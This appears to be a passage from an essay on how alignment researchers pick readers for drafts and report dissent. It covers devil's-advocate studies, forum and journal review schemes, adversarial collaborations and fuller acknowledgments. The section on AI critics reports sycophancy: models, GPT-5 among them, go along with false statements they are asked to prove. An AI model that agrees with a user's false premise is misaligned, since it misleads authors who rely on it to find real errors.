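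An author owes thanks to people who gave useful comments, which is a good reason to keep the names. But the author owes those thanks whether the draft is weak or strong, so the number of names should carry little weight.

Authors often add that any remaining mistakes are their own. Readers then know who takes the blame, but not whether the commenters agreed. The same list can include a friend who corrected the spelling and a critic who thought the central argument failed.

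The best argument for long lists is that they help readers spot conflicts of interest. Rose and Georg thank ten people by name for comments, besides the editor and Rose's dissertation committee. The ten include Alex Oettl, whose research on helpful colleagues they cite, and Daniel Opolot, who wrote a paper with both of them. Neither connection is suspicious, but an editor who wants an independent opinion of their paper knows to ask someone else.

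Readers of alignment work can use lists in the same way. Someone who read Mowshowitz's defence of AI 2027's timelines could learn from the acknowledgments that he had been an early reader. This works only when the author gives names, so nobody outside Anthropic can do it for the "very many" colleagues Amodei thanked without naming them. If authors shortened their lists to avoid overselling their drafts, the same people would still have influenced the text, but readers wouldn't know. More detail about what each person read and thought would probably help readers more than fewer names.

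## Which ways of choosing readers bring in real disagreement?

In the invented example of sixty possible readers, an objection that six of them held had only about a 4% chance of appearing in the published paper. Researchers have tried several ways to raise that chance. Each changes only some of the four steps, from the invitation to the author's final edit.

### Inviting someone who disagrees

If the author knows who holds the objection and invites that person, the chance rises from 4% to 12.5%. It is still low because the person may not reply, speak up or persuade her.

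Inviting an opponent is uncomfortable, so an author may prefer to ask a friendly colleague to argue the other side. The Catholic Church made this an official role in 1587, with a devil's advocate who argued against each candidate for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment, which began in 1998. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had written the messages in advance, so each participant saw two others agreeing and, in some groups, a third arguing for a much larger award. The third person's arguments were the same in all of these groups, but participants learned either that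 they were the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for them.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in defence of their own position. The devil's advocate exercise therefore seems to have made them surer that they were right.

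In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers gave groups a management problem and compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants didn't know what the first kind believed, but they knew that the second disagreed with the position she was arguing and that the third agreed with it. Only the real dissenter led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones. The third devil's advocate did no better than the other two, although she differed from the real dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to give up the role.

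In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members privately favoured the same option, while in others they were split, and some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly by affecting how confident members were.

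Dissenters can help a group even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates, and could identify the best one only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that began in agreement on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often, even when no member had initially favoured them.

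These experiments support inviting real opponents. But because Nemeth scripted her dissenters' arguments, she could measure how dissent changes other people's thinking but not whether a real opponent thinks of better objections, which matters more for a draft. A diligent colleague playing devil's advocate might still find the missing objection. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of assigned rather than real dissent in 25 groups. They found that devil's advocates led to better-quality assumptions than full counter-proposals, though the planning took longer.

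Real dissent can also do harm. Rice Business reports research linking strategic disagreement among senior managers to worse decisions and weaker company performance, because each side decides the other is wrong and stops listening. An author can avoid some of this by giving the critic a separate copy of the draft. But in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that one open challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. Readers who never see the critic's comments lose that benefit. The author could collect everyone's comments separately, then share the critic's with the other readers.

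The Catholic Church abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited a real critic, Christopher Hitchens, to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. He complained, among other things, that she had wanted to convert people to Catholicism. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. He was objecting to the Church's framing, and inviting him couldn't make the Church accept that objection.

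An author can also only invite opponents she knows about, so she probably needs someone else to choose readers whose objections have never occurred to her.

### Letting someone else choose

In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021), adamShimi announced that he and two other researchers would write in-depth reviews of Alignment Forum posts. They had some posts in mind but thought their list was biased towards topics they were comfortable with, so they asked for suggestions. Most of the people who answered suggested at least one post of their own, which meant volunteering to be read by reviewers they hadn't picked.

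One participant, johnswentworth, wanted authors who were confident in an idea to be able to ask readers to try to refute it. He said "this frame is wrong" would be a valid objection to the posts he was offering. Another participant warned that public reviews could be very uncomfortable for some authors and discourage them from writing. adamShimi thought anyone who published on an open forum would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that reviewers should at least notify authors first.

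The trial did produce a dispute about framing. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a post about what people could build with twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more computing power. According to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, the post mattered mostly if that much computing power could plausibly arrive soon. Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers and replied that his post didn't assume this and that he didn't believe it. He was using an existing forecasting framework that first estimates how much computing power advanced AI would need with 2020's knowledge. In the discussion, someone objected that a sceptical reader would still have no reason to think a much smaller increase was enough.

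Either the reviewers had misread the post or its argument had a gap. Both sides were public, so readers could judge which was true. In a private draft, Kokotajlo could have deleted the comment as a misunderstanding.

When forum members later discussed a more formal review process, several doubted that it would work. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper review*, one participant argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. In another comment, someone predicted that forum reviewers would not engage well with details because many didn't know enough about machine learning.

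The first issue of *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which published nine papers from a 2024 alignment conference, went further in removing authors' choice of readers. The organisers randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper to review two other papers. This prevented authors from picking sympathetic readers, but people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The process also took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly".

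Reviewers for the next conference's proceedings were offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing a public summary. The average cost was about $850 per paper. These rates were fairly generous, since Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal outside the field that pays reviewers $100 each.

Some of the same people are now setting up the Alignment Journal. In *An Alignment Journal*, they propose paying most reviewers $500–2,000 and spending an average of about $3,000 per paper. Authors may suggest reviewers, but editors will typically invite at most one of the people they suggest. Papers under review will appear on the journal's website, where any researcher can volunteer to review one. This could bring in someone the author has never heard of, but people who don't follow alignment research, such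 as accident investigators, are unlikely to visit the site.

In the example, if an editor picks ten of the sixty readers at random, the chance of publishing the objection rises to about 11%. If the objection appears whether or not the author accepts it, the chance roughly doubles, to 23%. The journal plans something close to this. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs on its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, but if they can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper.

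The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would clash over these abstracts in the conference proceedings, but they found very little conflict. That is encouraging if the abstracts were frank, but reviewers could also have avoided conflict by keeping them mild. Only accepted papers get an abstract, so readers won't see the objections that led to other papers being rejected.

*The Alignment Journal*, a 2026 update, names eight senior editors, including university professors and alignment specialists. One of the journal's advisers, Geoffrey Irving, co-founded Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. So some of the people choosing reviewers come from the same circle as the authors. At the time of the update, the journal was accepting papers by invitation and planned to open to everyone in October 2026.

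Many private drafts won't qualify for the journal's review. The journal expects to reject evaluations of AI models that offer no theoretical advance, which might include the invented paper on tests for deception. It will also reject agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and is unlikely to review work on governance for now. Nearly every paper must already be on a public preprint server, so the journal can't help with drafts that contain information hazards. Some government researchers, including staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, though the journal may let reviewers give their fee to charity.

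The Unjournal, a non-profit, finds research on open platforms and pays experts to evaluate it, so authors don't need to ask. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), staff considered covering more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal. These evaluations could reach authors who would never submit to a journal, but only after they have published.

### Getting opponents to work together

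In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on the same question and report the results jointly. This mainly changes the last step, because neither side can quietly drop the other's objections.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Over eight weeks they read material, discussed each other's arguments and updated their forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

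The participants hardly converged, but the project narrowed down why they disagreed. The organisers found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other's arguments. The sceptics put the chance of AI leading to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon things might go wrong, which a margin comment such as "5% is too high" would not have revealed.

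A joint statement takes less organising. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*, and argued that AI would spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In late 2025, authors from both sides listed their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AGI in a strong sense might not arrive this decade, and that if it did arrive soon it would not be a normal technology.

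Each side had conceded something that some of its readers might have expected it to deny. But a list of common ground isn't designed to present objections, and someone looking for what is wrong with AI 2027 would learn more from titotal. Both documents had also been public for months, but an author could use the same method on a draft by asking an opponent to help write a page on where they still disagree. This would take a lot of the opponent's time, and they would have to be willing to appear alongside the author.

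### Publishing without private clearance

If strangers are the readers most likely to question a draft's assumptions, an author could publish sooner and skip some rounds of private feedback. In late 2022, staff at MIRI published a post challenging two AI companies, Anthropic and DeepMind, to say publicly how they planned to align advanced AI. Rob, who wrote the post for his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, said Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan. Someone asked why MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft.

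One participant, who had interviewed many forum writers over the years, objected to making it the norm to send a draft to the organisation it discusses. The participant said this doubled or tripled the effort of writing about an organisation, and had already stopped people from saying important things several times. Rob added that people who weren't sure whom to contact, or found it intimidating to email MIRI, might never publish at all. He wanted sending a draft to be optional, and said MIRI had often done it.

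He also thought that after many rounds of private comments, a text tends to express the views of a group, so readers who treat it as one person's opinion may count the same beliefs twice. When people make mistakes in public and others correct them in the comments, readers can see how everyone reached their conclusions.

A critic in the thread replied that MIRI was a poor example of a group that needed protecting, since the community took whatever it wrote seriously. The critic argued that flawed criticism from such a prominent group could discourage less well-known people who disagreed. The critic added that MIRI's staff were paid for this work and could easily email the companies, and that the post was misleading if a company had done serious strategic thinking. The critic also doubted that forums could reliably review difficult work, since that takes more time than most commenters will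 give.

Both sides seem to be right about different authors. Strangers corrected AI 2027 within weeks because it was famous, but an unknown author who publishes early may get no careful readers. A company that an essay criticises really disagrees with it, though, so an author who never sends the company a draft misses an obvious source of objections. The harm comes from requiring the company's approval, or from waiting for a reply that may not come.

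An author can avoid both by giving a publication date when sending the draft. Elizabeth, a writer on the effective altruism forum, was wary of the practice but tried it and kept a record. She contacted 14 people and organisations mentioned in a post, and 10 replied by the start of the next day. Three organisations hadn't replied when she published a week later, and the post had criticised only one of them. The replies led her to remove two examples and clarify two others, and she was glad she had asked.

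This is a single post, and nobody had more than a few paragraphs to check, which she thought made the replies faster than usual. The replies improved details, but her record doesn't mention anyone challenging the post as a whole. One person became anxious because the passage about them was still full of notes to the author, so sending an early draft also carries small social risks.

In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky and Soares said they were thinking of publishing their criticisms of OpenAI's alignment plan, and asked readers to write down their own first. Readers who do this can't simply echo a more famous critic. With almost no extra effort, an author could ask commenters for their main objection before giving them access to the shared document. This would make their opinions more independent, even if the author chose the same commenters.

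Authors can't undo publication, so none of this suits a draft that contains an information hazard. MIRI accepted that companies would have to obscure the sensitive parts of their plans. An author can do the same, but strangers then can't check whatever depends on those parts.

### Using AI models as critics

An AI model always replies, and it doesn't risk losing a future invitation by criticising a draft. It will also read an appendix that a hundred people skip, and doing so might have been enough to catch the 45-month limit in AI 2027's timelines model. According to *An Alignment Journal*, the reviewing service Refine costs $30–50 per paper, takes about half an hour, and produces reports that people generally consider much better than those of standard chatbots. The journal's organisers plan to give reviewers a report of this kind only after they submit their own first assessment, so that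 it doesn't influence them.

Published tests of AI reviewers' accuracy go out of date quickly. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son and colleagues gave AI models 83 papers containing 91 known errors that had each led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its complaints matched one of them. Some of its other complaints may have been valid, and models have improved a great deal since. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) is meant to compare AI reviews with those of The Unjournal's paid experts. That test would be closer to commenting on a draft, but it was still in progress in October 2025.

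Models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested this in *BrokenMath* (2025) by altering competition problems into false but plausible statements, then asking models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better. The result is relevant to framing because an author who asks a chatbot to improve the argument in section three may also be giving it a false starting point and asking for help with the rest.

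The author can reduce the problem by telling the model that someone else wrote the draft, or by asking for the best case that the whole project is misconceived. The model is then playing devil's advocate, and if Nemeth's results carry over, the author may respond by thinking of more reasons why she was right, but the model could still raise an objection she had never considered. This is a guess, because nobody in Nemeth's experiments faced an AI critic.

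Asking several models helps less than it seems, because the AI judges that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes. A model may also have learned its assumptions from the alignment literature the author has been reading. An Anthropic researcher who consults Claude is asking a model whose values come partly from a document the researcher's colleagues wrote. Using an outside service also means sharing a confidential draft with it. People at AI companies can avoid this by using an internal model, but independent researchers don't have one.

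AI critics are probably most useful for checking every number and step with little effort, so that the author can ask human readers to focus on the premise. A model's report of no errors is weak evidence that the framing is sound.

### Writing a more informative acknowledgment

Changing who reads a draft doesn't help the public judge it unless the author reports how those readers responded. *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel's first announcement of the Alignment Journal, has a typical acknowledgment. It thanks three people for their "support and feedback" and says the managing editors are responsible for any mistakes. The same post lists the journal's advisory board, so readers can see that two of the three were on it, but they can't tell what any of the three thought of the plan.

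For the invented paper on testing models for deception, a fuller entry might read:

> I invited twelve people to comment on this draft, and seven did. Ruth Garvey and Dan Pell, who work on my team, read all of it and agree with the main claim. Marta Wirth, a statistician I asked, checked only the estimate in section 4 and persuaded me to lower it from 90% to 70%. Colin Ashe, who maintains software in daily use and was chosen by a colleague on another team, read sections 1 to 3. He still thinks testing before release is the wrong approach, because models can change afterwards. I reply to him in section 6. Two other readers corrected the references. One reader disagreed with the main claim and asked not to be named. Everyone named here has approved what I say about them.

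Readers learn more from this version than from an ordinary list, which would have thanked the same people in one line. They learn that only two people are known to have read the whole paper, that both are the author's colleagues, and that the one reader she didn't choose rejects its premise. They also learn what his objection is, so anyone who shares it knows the author has heard it. The number of people who didn't reply is useful too, although readers can't tell whether those people were critics or just busy.

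Getting approval from seven readers might take a dozen extra emails. The author could also summarise an objection unfairly, so it's safer to let critics write their own sentence. Some will refuse to be named, as one of Carlsmith's invited reviewers refused to have a review published. An anonymous sentence is better than leaving the objection out. For a draft with a secret appendix, the author can say how many people read the appendix and whether any disagreed, without describing its contents.

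The larger obstacle is that few authors will volunteer to report their critics' objections while their rivals simply list seventy friendly readers. Carlsmith published entire reviews that rejected his conclusions, but his employer had commissioned them. A forum or funder could make reporting objections normal by asking every author to do it, so that a list of names alone would start to look incomplete.
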